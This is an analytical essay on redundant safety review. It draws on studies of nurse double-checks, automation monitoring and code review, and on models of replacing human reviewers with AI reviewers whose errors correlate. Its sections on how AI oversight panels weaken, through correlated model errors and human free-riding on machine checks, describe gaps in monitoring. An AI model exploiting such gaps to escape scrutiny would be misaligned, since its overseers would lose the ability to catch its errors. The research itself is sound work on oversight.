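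*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer and finds support for two of them, common-mode error and shirking. In an earlier conference version, administrators hire more guards whenever security seems too low. The number of infiltrators then grows faster than the force, because the organisation's capacity to control its guards stays the same. Security falls, and the administrators hire even more guards. Shirking makes the force inefficient and worsens the damage from infiltrators. Overcompensation does not backfire by itself, but it leaves the system more vulnerable to infiltration. Because the simulation assumes Sagan's mechanisms, it can test whether his argument is coherent, but not how real guards behave.

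Bunn suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage, in which both sides carry harmless weapons similar to those used in laser tag. But the guards know when these exercises will happen, and Bunn recognised that they would therefore probably shirk less than usual.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) writes that American hospitals borrowed the idea from engineering in the 1960s, and that it spread around the world without anyone testing whether it reduced errors on wards. Westbrook studies patient safety at Macquarie University and belongs to a coalition that wants to end mandatory double-checking.

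Some early evidence favoured having a second nurse check medicines. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) reviewed research up to 2010 and found only one randomised trial in a clinical setting. The trial recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two, figures also cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018). The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to about one fewer error per 1,160 medicines.

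*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) tested pairs of nurses in a simulated emergency with planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check identified errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to single-check. The second check seemed to help, but most pairs still missed the errors. Some second nurses also did harm by reassuring a colleague whose worry was justified or by hurrying them along. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the other only measured how often nurses followed the policy.

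Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in a Sydney hospital. For 3,563 of these doses, hospital policy required an independent double check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect. The nurses did this for only 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, one nurse primed the other, for example by naming the drug to be checked. Errors were about as common with a double check (72 per 100 doses) as without a complete one (71 per 100). These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors.

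The second check may still have been useful. Only 231 doses went without a complete one, and the results are compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher.

For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional, and nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. The doses that got a second check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for those that one nurse checked alone, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for patient, nurse and ward characteristics. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. They may have asked when they were in doubt, which would give the second nurse a reason to look closely. But nurses who found time for an optional check may also have been more careful in general.

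A primed check may be free-riding, with the second nurse saving effort by relying on the first, but both nurses can also make the same mistake when neither has slackened. A nurse who has just heard the wrong drug name may misread the label even while looking carefully. The observers recorded the steps of each check and the errors that followed, but had no way to record how much attention anyone paid.

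In a randomised simulation published in 2026, Westbrook's team had 82 nurses from two children's hospitals check sets of medicines containing planted errors. Each nurse worked both alone and as one of a pair who checked independently. The last column of the table is a calculation of what two nurses would catch if each checked as well as a nurse working alone and they missed errors independently. The calculation assumes that both nurses in a pair had similar experience.

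| Nurses' experience | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught with an independent double check | Expected from two independent nurses at full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, two nurses caught more errors than one but took about five minutes longer over each set of medicines. Experienced nurses benefited from a second checker, and their results came close to the calculated figure. Double-checking made no significant difference for less experienced nurses.

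Westbrook attributes the disappointing results to *social loafing*, putting less effort into a task because others share it, and writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. The 10% refers to individual nurses, since the pairs as a whole did better than one nurse. If both nurses in a pair were 10% less likely to detect errors and missed them independently, the pair would still have caught about 84%. A drop of that size explains less than half of the gap between the expected 88.6% and the observed 77.7%. Either the second nurse's effort fell more than the first's, or both tended to miss the same errors.

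The evidence of free-riding is stronger for the less experienced nurses. They detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The first checker has no colleague's verdict to defer to but knows that someone else will look. In Varian's model, someone who goes first may likewise leave the work to the next person. The trial measured detection and time, not effort, so the missed errors only suggest that the nurses tried less hard when checking first.

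Other research on nurses points to causes unrelated to free-riding. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and concluded that nurses skip or dilute the second check largely because of working conditions, such as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and sometimes the lack of a second nurse. In one of the studies, however, nurses said they consciously skipped the check when the risk seemed low or when they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy, which is closer to free-riding.

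Clearer instructions can also improve a check without changing anyone's reason to rely on a colleague. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, describes a simulation in which the second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for a different patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that included a specific instruction to verify the patient's identity. Many of those who missed the error with the general checklist were presumably willing to look but didn't know what to look for.

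If the second check achieves little, hospitals should be able to drop it safely. Westbrook describes a study of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Konwinski and colleagues (2024) found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay over 40 months and 4,417 patients. Rare harms could have been missed, and a policy change in one unit is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. A British study listed in the ISRCTN clinical research registry is testing a move towards single-checking in three hospital trusts, in preparation for such a trial.

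A second reader helped more clearly in a trial involving 1,680 patients at six French emergency departments. Three times a day during the test periods, doctors briefly presented cases to a colleague, who gave feedback. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* reports that this significantly reduced adverse events, mainly by reducing near misses. The trial did not measure effort, but the procedure makes it hard for the second doctor to approve a case without considering it, because they have to respond to the presenter in person. Describing a case aloud may also help the first doctor notice a mistake.

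### Two people watching one machine

Laboratory studies of people who monitor automated systems measure effort more directly. An early one, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to overlook a problem that the automated devices had failed to report and to follow an automated instruction that other information contradicted. The study did not record how closely each person monitored the system, so the crew members may have made less effort, or they may have made the same mistakes.

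Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin designed a task that records whether people check an automatic controller. Participants run a simulated chemical plant, where they order supplies, change coolant and supervise the controller. It reports the state of each reaction chamber and proposes an action. Participants can accept the report and proposal or check them by opening two raw readings, which leaves less time for the other jobs. The computer logs every click.

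Domeinski and colleagues (2007) found that people checked less when they believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same controller. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found the same in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, and their participants also missed more unexpected failures when they had a crewmate. Neither study compared the combined performance of two people with that of one, and the participants who worked alone did so well that a pair could have done little better.

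*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment with 36 participants, nearly all of them students. Half worked alone, and half believed they shared the monitoring with the person at the next workstation, whom they could neither see nor talk to. The paired participants were told that only the pair's joint result would count. People working alone made an average of 112 full checks out of 144 opportunities, and people with a partner made 85. At least one member of each pair made a full check on 125 occasions, which was not significantly more than 112.

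Cymek and colleagues concluded that slackening can cancel the benefit of a second person, but their data are also consistent with a partial loss. Two people who each checked as often as those working alone, without coordinating, would have covered about 137 of the 144 opportunities. The pairs achieved about half of that possible gain, and with only 36 participants, a real gain of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Each pair also made about 169 checks in total, about 50% more than one person working alone. This is much less crowding out than in Varian's model, where a second identical reviewer adds nothing to the total.

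People working alone checked slightly more often as the 48-minute session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less often. The pairs' advantage was clearest in the first eight minutes and had almost disappeared by the end. Real shifts last much longer, and a longer experiment would be needed to show whether the decline continues.

That experiment measured effort but not errors caught, because the controller never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) measured both in two further experiments. Participants who expected only their team's performance to be evaluated made fewer checks than those working alone and found 25% fewer failures each. Pairs of them did no better than one person working alone. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

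The size of the drop does not fully explain the pairs' poor results. If a person working alone finds fewer than about 89% of failures, two people who each find a quarter fewer should still find more between them, provided they miss failures independently. So either people working alone found nearly everything, partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest advantage.

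The effect of feedback rules out lack of skill as the main cause, because the same kind of participant could do the task well when individual results mattered. Free-riding is harder to separate from diffusion of responsibility. In the 2016 experiment, participants with a partner recognised that they were not solely responsible for monitoring, but they reported about as much motivation and sense of liability as those working alone. This is slight evidence against a weakened sense of duty. Those with a partner may instead have spent the time on the other two tasks, which they had to do alone, and an economist would call that free-riding.

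However, participants received a fixed €15 or course credit, so they had no financial stake in catching failures, unlike the reviewers in the models. They also didn't know how often their partner was checking. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants would check more if they learned that their partner had stopped, as free-riders would.

### A named reviewer instead of a team

The largest experiment on shared responsibility for review comes from software. At Meta, at least one colleague must accept a code change before it can go into use. The change's author can ask a particular person or a whole team to review it. Rigby and colleagues at the company suspected that team members were each leaving the job to someone else. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* reports their spring 2023 experiment, which divided 12,500 authors into two groups. When an author in one group asked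 only a team, software also assigned the change to one person, chosen at random from the three most suitable reviewers.

Changes spent 11.6% less time in review. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, so there was no sign that they rushed. Meta then introduced the system for all changes that had only a team assigned.

This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, except that the code can't go into use until somebody accepts it, so leaving the review to others causes a delay. Where work goes ahead unless somebody objects, the same reluctance could let it go ahead without anyone having read it.

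Even the delay may not be entirely due to free-riding. A message to a whole team is easier to overlook, and willing reviewers may hold back because they think a colleague has already started. Assigning one person would solve those problems too. Hillenbrand and colleagues found among online workers that a large group does not always make people hold back. Rigby and colleagues did not report whether the delay was worse in larger teams, which might have helped distinguish the explanations.

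Rigby and colleagues also did not measure how many faults the reviewers found. Viewing time is a rough measure of effort, since someone can leave a page open without reading it. The result is therefore much better evidence about speed than about safety. When Meta announced the system, one developer worried that named reviewers would have less time for other people's code. Rigby and colleagues checked the changes that already had an individual reviewer and found no significant increase in their review time.

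## What changes in the models when a reviewer is automated

If the head of the organisation gives one of the five reviewers' places to an *automated reviewer*, several assumptions in the earlier models need to change. An automated reviewer is a software system, today usually a language model, that checks the safety assessment instead of a person or alongside people.

A careful check of the assessment took a person 50 hours, whereas a language model can get through the assessment in minutes, and the organisation pays for the computing. People decide how carefully to check by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. How thoroughly a language model checks depends mainly on its training and instructions, although it may still do less than its designers intended. Colleagues can only guess whether a person will read the file, but they can test a language model beforehand on files with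 planted errors. Five copies of one model also tend to overlook the same things, unlike five people with different backgrounds.

### A machine that always checks

Assume at first that the machine makes a valid careful check of every file and that everyone knows this. In the earlier threshold game, five people needed three careful checks, and *c*/*v* was 0.2. In the symmetric equilibrium with the most checking, each person checked 76% of the time and the group reached its threshold 90.6% of the time.

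If the machine replaces one person, the remaining four need only two checks among them. Each is pivotal when exactly one of the other three checks, so *p* solves

3*p*(1 − *p*)² = 0.2,

which gives 0.69 in the highest equilibrium. The chance that at least two of the four check is then 90.8%. If the machine joins the panel and nobody leaves, five people need two checks. The condition becomes

4*p*(1 − *p*)³ = 0.2,

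which gives 0.55, and the success rate falls to 86.9%. The table extends the calculation to more machines. It is a worked illustration, and none of its figures are measurements.

| Panel | Human checks still needed | Tipping point | Chance that each person checks | Average checks, machines included | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 24% | 76% | 3.80 | 90.6% |
| 4 people, 1 machine | 2 | 8% | 69% | 3.76 | 90.8% |
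| 3 people, 2 machines | 1 | none | 55% | 3.66 | 91.1% |
| 2 people, 3 machines | 0 | none | 0% | 3.00 | 100% |
| 5 people, 1 machine | 2 | 6% | 55% | 3.75 | 86.9% |
| 5 people, 2 machines | 1 | none | 33% | 3.66 | 86.6% |
| 5 people, 3 machines | 0 | none | 0% | 3.00 | 100% |

Replacing people with machines makes little difference until the machines can meet the threshold alone, because replacement reduces both the size of the group and the number of human checks it needs. Adding a machine without removing anyone reduces only the number of human checks needed. Four people with a machine succeed more often than five people with the same machine, so the loss comes from having one more person to rely on.

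When the machine adds one check, the five people make an average of 1.05 fewer between them, so the average total hardly changes. But the number of people who check varies more when each does so 55% of the time than when each does so 76% of the time, and the risk that the panel misses its threshold rises from 9.4% to 13.1%. The reviewers are very slightly better off, at 0.759*v* each instead of 0.755*v*, because they save effort. People outside the organisation face the higher risk without saving any effort.

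Replacement leaves success almost unchanged partly because of the particular numbers chosen. If *c*/*v* is 0.3, replacing two people raises success from 78% to 84%. If it is 0.1, the same change lowers success slightly, from 97.2% to 96.8%. Keeping all five people and adding a machine lowers success in both cases, to 74% and 95.4% respectively.

Automation also makes a collapse less likely. Human checks become strategic substitutes once people check more often than (needed − 1)/(people − 1). For five people, that point is 50% without a machine, 25% with one machine and zero with two. With two machines, a person who expects nobody else to read knows that their own check will complete the threshold, and they will make it because *c* is less than *v*. The equilibrium in which nobody checks therefore disappears. With one machine it survives, because one person reading alone would still leave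 the panel a check short, but the tipping point falls from 24% to 8% or less. A head gains much more from a machine when reviewers have given up than when they are diligent.

The asymmetric equilibria avoid the loss. With five people and one machine, two particular people can check while the other three sign without looking. Both checkers are certain to be pivotal, the panel always meets its threshold, and the machine saves one person's work without reducing safety. As before, the head could bring this about by naming the two who check.

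The closest published model, in *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022), is a more general threshold game in which group members risk losing their savings unless enough of them contribute. Some members are artificial agents with fixed behaviour, and the rest gradually copy whichever choice has had the higher payoff. Adding *a* agents that always contribute turns a game with *N* members and a threshold of *M* into one with *N* − *a* members and a threshold of *M* − *a*, as in the replacement rows above. Once the agents met the threshold alone, the others had no reason to contribute. But in groups of six that needed five contributors, having many of these agents made the others contribute more, because the target was within reach.

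Adding a machine would make a real panel worse only if the reviewers cut back far enough. If the five reviewers kept checking 76% of the time, success would rise to 98.7%. It would fall below the original 90.6% only if they checked less than about 59% of the time, and in equilibrium they check 55% of the time. Real reviewers may not cut back that much, since Ginzburg notes that experiments on the volunteer's dilemma typically do not find that larger groups fail more often.

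### When the machine is less reliable than people think

These calculations assume that people know exactly what the machine does. Suppose instead that it replaces one reviewer and its checks are worthless, but the four people believe that it works. Each of them then checks 69% of the time, which would be enough if they needed two checks. They actually need three, and they get three only 63% of the time.

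If the four people know that the machine is worthless, the result is better than with five people. Three of the four must check, so they can rely little on one another. In the highest equilibrium, each checks 92% of the time and the panel succeeds 96.7% of the time. The drawback is a higher tipping point, 31% compared with 24% for the original five. Terrucha and colleagues found similar compensation in their model, where people contributed more when grouped with agents that never contributed, provided the risk of disaster was high.

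A small known fault does much less damage. If the machine makes a valid check on nine files in ten, and people know that rate but not which files it fails on, success is 90.3%. So a head who installs a machine has good reason to share its test results with the panel, including the bad ones.

### Errors that reviewers share

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 1% of the time. Now suppose that the reviewers are copies of one model, and that the model cannot recognise 8% of errors. Each copy misses all of these and, at random, about 2% of the others, or about 10% in total. Adding the second copy then lowers the probability that an error escapes review from 10% to just over 8%, instead of to 1%, and more copies cannot lower it below 8%.

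If a model misses 10% of errors, adding a person who independently misses 10% would reduce the share missed by both to 1%. A rather careless person who independently misses 30% would still reduce it to 3%, and so would help more than a second copy of the model, which would tend to miss the same errors as the first.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about techniques for keeping AI systems safe. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, all of them fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures coincide perfectly. They compared seven techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are shared. They would therefore often prioritize a technique that fails in different conditions over one that fails less often.

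For any two reviewers with the same miss probability *m*, the chance that both miss an error is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if they are independent and one if they always miss the same things. The two copies in the example have a correlation of about 0.78.

Two large comparisons showed that different language models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models matched more often, even if they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*,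 used a measure that corrects for accuracy and also found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after correcting for those models' accuracy. If a language model helped to write the safety assessment, a similar model may be a poor choice to review it.

Work from 2026 converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much information as

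*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*, so a correlation of 0.4 limits a panel of any size to 2.5 votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the errors may be differences of opinion. Still, across three such datasets, human annotators scored 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes and the models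 scored 2.2 to 2.5.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt added less to the panel than a new family. The panel still outperformed each of its members. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses, including three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5).

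| Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

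The three leading models were right about 92% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, against 0.40 between models from Google alone, so choosing a different supplier made little difference. Leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. Mixing them therefore gave the highest number of effective votes, although on one of the two datasets the three leading models reached better verdicts without the small ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of effective votes summarises lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority will be.

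Majority voting also understates how useful a review panel can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Nobody can tell which model to believe in a multiple-choice test, but a reviewer who finds an error in a safety assessment can point to the page so that the head can check it. If the head follows up every objection, the panel can benefit from its one good reviewer, but the head must also follow up the false alarms.

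The evidence closest to this kind of review comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and technical writing produced by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the test, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Reviews by a cheaper outside model were no better than reviews by the model that wrote the work. Song's records of the same-model reviews were also incomplete, which makes the comparison less certain.

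A person and a machine might be expected to miss fewer of the same hazards than two people would. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that a mediocre machine can be a useful second check in a laboratory because it does not get tired or used to danger. If a person notices 80% of hazards and a machine 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss only 6%. On a night shift, when the person may notice only 50%, both miss 15%. The person's rate could fall from 80% to about 33% before the pair missed more than the person originally did alone. But Radpour identifies uncritical deference as the most dangerous case, because a person who accepts whatever the machine reports also accepts its misses, which are then no longer independent of the person's.

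### When three checks are not three checks

The head wants a low escape probability, and the threshold of three careful checks is a proxy for it. Three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors let through 0.1%. Three copies of the model in the example let through 8%, or 80 times as much, even though they also count as three checks. In the earlier table, panels with three machines succeed 100% of the time only because success in the game means three checks.

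Counting checks measures safety reasonably well as long as each check removes about the same share of the remaining errors, regardless of who has already checked. Copies of the same model fail this condition badly, and different models seem to fail it less. The simplest correction is to count all copies of a model as one check. A panel of five people and three copies would then still need two checks from the people.

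The correction also affects human reviewers' incentives. Suppose that three copies of the model have already checked the assessment in the original example, where catching the error was worth 1,000 hours to each reviewer and a careful check took 50. Reviewers who believe that the copies' errors are independent estimate the escape probability at 0.1%, so they value another check at 0.9 hours and don't make it. The real probability is 8%. A reviewer who knows this, and whose own misses are independent of the model's, values a check at 72 hours and reads the assessment, which reduces the escape probability to 0.8%. Shared errors therefore do most harm when people don't know about them, because people then stop checking where the models are weak.

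### Replacing one person in a chain

In the threshold game, people don't work in any particular order, so it makes no difference whom the machine replaces. It can matter a great deal when people work in sequence and can see whether the previous person did their part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025) studied a principal who must decide which member of such a team to replace with a single AI agent. The AI always makes an effort and costs the principal *c*, the same as a worker's effort costs the worker. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays workers only if it does. Workers' efforts are strategic complements.

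Let *w* be a worker's pay if the project succeeds, *pₖ* the chance of success when *k* people or machines make an effort, and *ζ* the chance of success if this worker shirks. In a team of three, the worker makes an effort as long as *p₃w* − *c* is at least *ζw*, so the principal has to pay

*w* = *c* / (*p₃* − *ζ*).

The principal wants *ζ* to be low, and a chain of people makes it low because each person who sees the previous one shirk will shirk too. The threat of setting off this sequence keeps everyone working. An AI that works regardless breaks the sequence, because the person after it sees a completed task and works too. Shirking then does less damage to the project, so the principal has to pay the others more to prevent it.

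Suppose that success is certain if all three make an effort, and that each missing effort halves the probability of success. The table gives the principal's expected cost, calculated from Cheng and colleagues' formulas.

| Whom the AI replaces | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.48*c* |
| The first worker | 4.33*c* |
| The middle worker | 5.00*c* |
| The last worker | 4.33*c* |
| The first worker 45% of the time, the last 55% | 4.27*c* |

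Replacing the middle worker in a team of three with an AI makes the team more expensive than having no AI, even though the AI works as well as a person and costs no more than a person's effort. If the first worker shirks, the AI and the last worker still do their parts, so the project has a 50% chance of success instead of the 12.5% it would have without the AI. The first worker's pay therefore has to rise from 1.14*c* to 2*c*. Cheng and colleagues proved that the best strategy for a team of three never replaces the middle worker.

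They also proved that the principal should choose at random which worker to replace, and not tell the team which one. The middle worker needs 1.33*c* if the AI is certain to be at the front and 2*c* if it is certain to be at the end. With the odds in the table, these would average 1.70*c*, but a worker who does not know where the AI is will accept 1.63*c*. The principal could keep the position hidden by switching the AI between projects or shifts.

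The principal sometimes does better by leaving the AI idle part of the time. This is true exactly when *p₁*² is greater than *p₀p₃*, meaning that the first effort multiplies the chance of success by more than the other two do together. Suppose the chance is 1% with no effort, 20% with one, 45% with two and 90% with three. If the team knows that the AI is always present, the chance of success when the first worker shirks is still 20% instead of 1%, so the worker's expected pay has to be 1.29*c*, compared with 1.01*c* in a team of people. Sometimes using no AI keeps the first worker unsure whether anyone else's effort is guaranteed.

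The extra costs would disappear if the AI copied the human threat and stopped working whenever the person before it had shirked. In the example with halving, the principal would then always replace the last worker, at a total cost of 3.48*c*. This would be a strange design for a safety review, since the last reviewer would let errors through to punish an earlier one. The advice to conceal the AI is also awkward for a review panel, because people who do not know which checks came from a machine cannot allow for the errors it tends to miss. The warning about position applies more easily to safety review. If the second reviewer's job includes noticing whether the first really read the file, replacing the second with a machine that works whether or not the first did removes a reason for the first to be careful.

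### When everyone can use the machine

Reviewers may also use AI on their own initiative. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Collaborating with GenAI*, describe a "managed shared-benefit game" in which a manager picks a team and free generative AI does the work of anyone left out. Each team member receives a fixed share of the project's value, and the manager keeps the rest. Members choose how much effort to make and can use the same AI.

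In their example, two workers each receive 30% of a project worth 8*s₁s₂*, where *s₁* and *s₂* are their contributions. Worker 1 contributes √*e₁* with or without the AI, while worker 2 contributes √*e₂* without it and √(*e₂* + 0.2) with it, where *e₁* and *e₂* are their efforts. Effort ranges from zero to one and is more burdensome for worker 2.

Without AI, worker 1 makes full effort and worker 2 chooses 0.25, so the project is worth 4. With AI, the same effort from worker 2 would contribute more than before, but worker 2 stops working because the AI alone contributes 0.45, nearly as much as the earlier 0.5. The project's value falls to 3.58. Worker 2's payoff doubles from 0.53 to 1.07, while worker 1 and the manager both lose. But the manager can do better by replacing worker 2 with the AI, which raises the manager's payoff from 1.43 to 2.50 and leaves worker 2 with nothing.

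Taitler and Ben-Porat proved that, however little an AI adds to a person's contribution, there is some game in which introducing it reduces that person's effort from the maximum to zero. Such games may be rare.

However, replacing everyone who seems to add little can be a mistake. Efforts in this game are again complements, so one person's work gives the others more reason to work. The best team can include someone who contributes almost nothing beyond what the AI would, because the others would slacken if that person left. Taitler and Ben-Porat simulated 10,000 games with 12 workers whose contributions multiply together, and the best team had at least ten members in about 70% of them. They then had the manager remove people who did not seem worth their share, assuming the others would work as hard as before, and repeat this after the others had adjusted. This removed everyone in about 80%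 of the games.

The advice for a review panel depends on whether its members' efforts are complements or substitutes. If each reviewer covers a separate part of the assessment and any gap makes the others' work pointless, removing the reviewer with the least to add could start the same kind of decline. If they all read the same document and already check often, replacing one of them with a machine may help, since four people with a machine did better than five people in the threshold game.

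## How people check work that a machine has already checked

When a machine checks the safety assessment first, the human reviewers are looking for errors it missed. In the original example, a careful check was worth 900 hours to a reviewer who was sure that there was an error and that nobody else would read the file. If the probability that an error remains after the machine's review is *ε*, the same check is worth 900*ε* hours. The check takes 50 hours, so the reviewer skips it if *ε* is below about 5.6%.

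An organisation can do little to change its reviewers' personal stake in a safe release. It can pay them to check, but it has to pay more as the machine improves.

### Paying people to find rare errors

Suppose that an organisation pays a checker a bonus *R* for each file that turns out to be correct, and nothing for a file with an error. The machine leaves an error in a file with probability *ε*. A careful check costs the checker *c* in effort and, to keep things simple, always finds and corrects the error. Someone who checks gets *R* − *c* for certain, and someone who passes on the machine's work unread gets (1 − *ε*)*R* on average. Checking is worthwhile only if

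*R* − *c* ≥ (1 − *ε*)*R*, which gives *R* ≥ *c*/*ε*.

The bonus has to grow in inverse proportion to the machine's error rate. The last two columns of the table extend the calculation to the organisation, which loses *L* whenever an error gets through. A check prevents an expected loss of *εL*, so it is worth the effort if *L* is above *c*/*ε*. But the organisation has to pay *c*/*ε* to get the check done, so it gains only if *L* is above *c*/*ε*².

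| Machine's error rate | Smallest bonus per file | Loss per error that makes a check worth the effort | Loss per error that makes the bonus worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10*c* | 10*c* | 100*c* |
| 1% | 100*c* | 100*c* | 10,000*c* |
| 0.1% | 1,000*c* | 1,000*c* | 1,000,000*c* |

If a check takes one hour, the error rate is 1% and an error loses the organisation 5,000 hours of work, each check saves 50 hours on average. The organisation would still do better without the check, because the bonus comes to 100 hours.

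Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton, they conclude that even when people and AI would do best together, an organisation may rationally delay adopting better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

Most of the bonus pays the checker for the machine's work. At an error rate of 1%, the checker receives 100*c* for an effort of *c*. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe the same "free-riding effect" in investment firms. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay more to get the worker to make an effort.

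The paradox assumes that the organisation can't fine the checker. A wage of *c* combined with a fine of *c*/*ε* for each missed error would give the same incentive, and a perfect checker would never pay it. But real checkers sometimes miss errors despite trying, and few would accept a job in which one mistake cost them the pay for a thousand files.

More elaborate bonuses don't remove the problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved that when pay is proportional to the number of correct files, maintaining a given level of effort costs at least *C*/*ε* per file, where *C* depends on the level. They also proved that under any payment rule based only on which of a given set of files are correct, the cost grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*ε*, provided that more correct files never mean less pay and the checker values every extra dollar equally.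 Such rules include random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and bonuses for agreeing with other checkers.

This second limit is much weaker. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*ε* rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. The theorem therefore does not rule out schemes far cheaper than a simple bonus, although the cost of every such scheme still grows without bound as the machine's error rate approaches zero. Yin and colleagues propose planting some files in which the AI is deliberately wrong, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on the AI's natural error rate.

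It also helps if people can tell where the machine is likely to fail. Suppose it gets 1% of files wrong, and all its errors are in a recognisable tenth of the files. The error rate there is 10%, so a bonus of 10*c* is enough, and the organisation pays it on only one file in ten. The average cost falls from 100*c* per file to 1*c*. The numbers are illustrative, but they fit the advice in Wharton's summary that organisations benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

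### Small differences in skill

People who work with AI can often do the task themselves instead. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that they may accept a machine's answer even when they know their own would be more accurate. Someone who values a correct answer at ten hours of work will spend an hour working out their own answer only if this raises their chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. If they are right 90% of the time, they would therefore accept the answer of a machine that is right 82% of the time.

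Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add the choice of how carefully to check. In their model, a worker can do the task by hand, give it to an AI and pass on the result unread, or give it to an AI and check the result. A worker who spots an error redoes the task. Workers differ in how quickly they can do the task and how well they spot the AI's errors.

The table uses the values from Huang and colleagues' main numerical example, in which a correct result is worth 8 to the worker, a wrong one is worth −6, and the worker is right 75% of the time without AI. Doing the task by hand takes effort worth 1. The weak checker has a tenth of the strong checker's ability to verify, as measured in the model. The percentages are calculated from the paper's formulas.

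| AI's accuracy | What the weak checker does | Weak checker's success rate | AI errors the strong checker spots | Strong checker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Works by hand | 75% | 61% | 81% |
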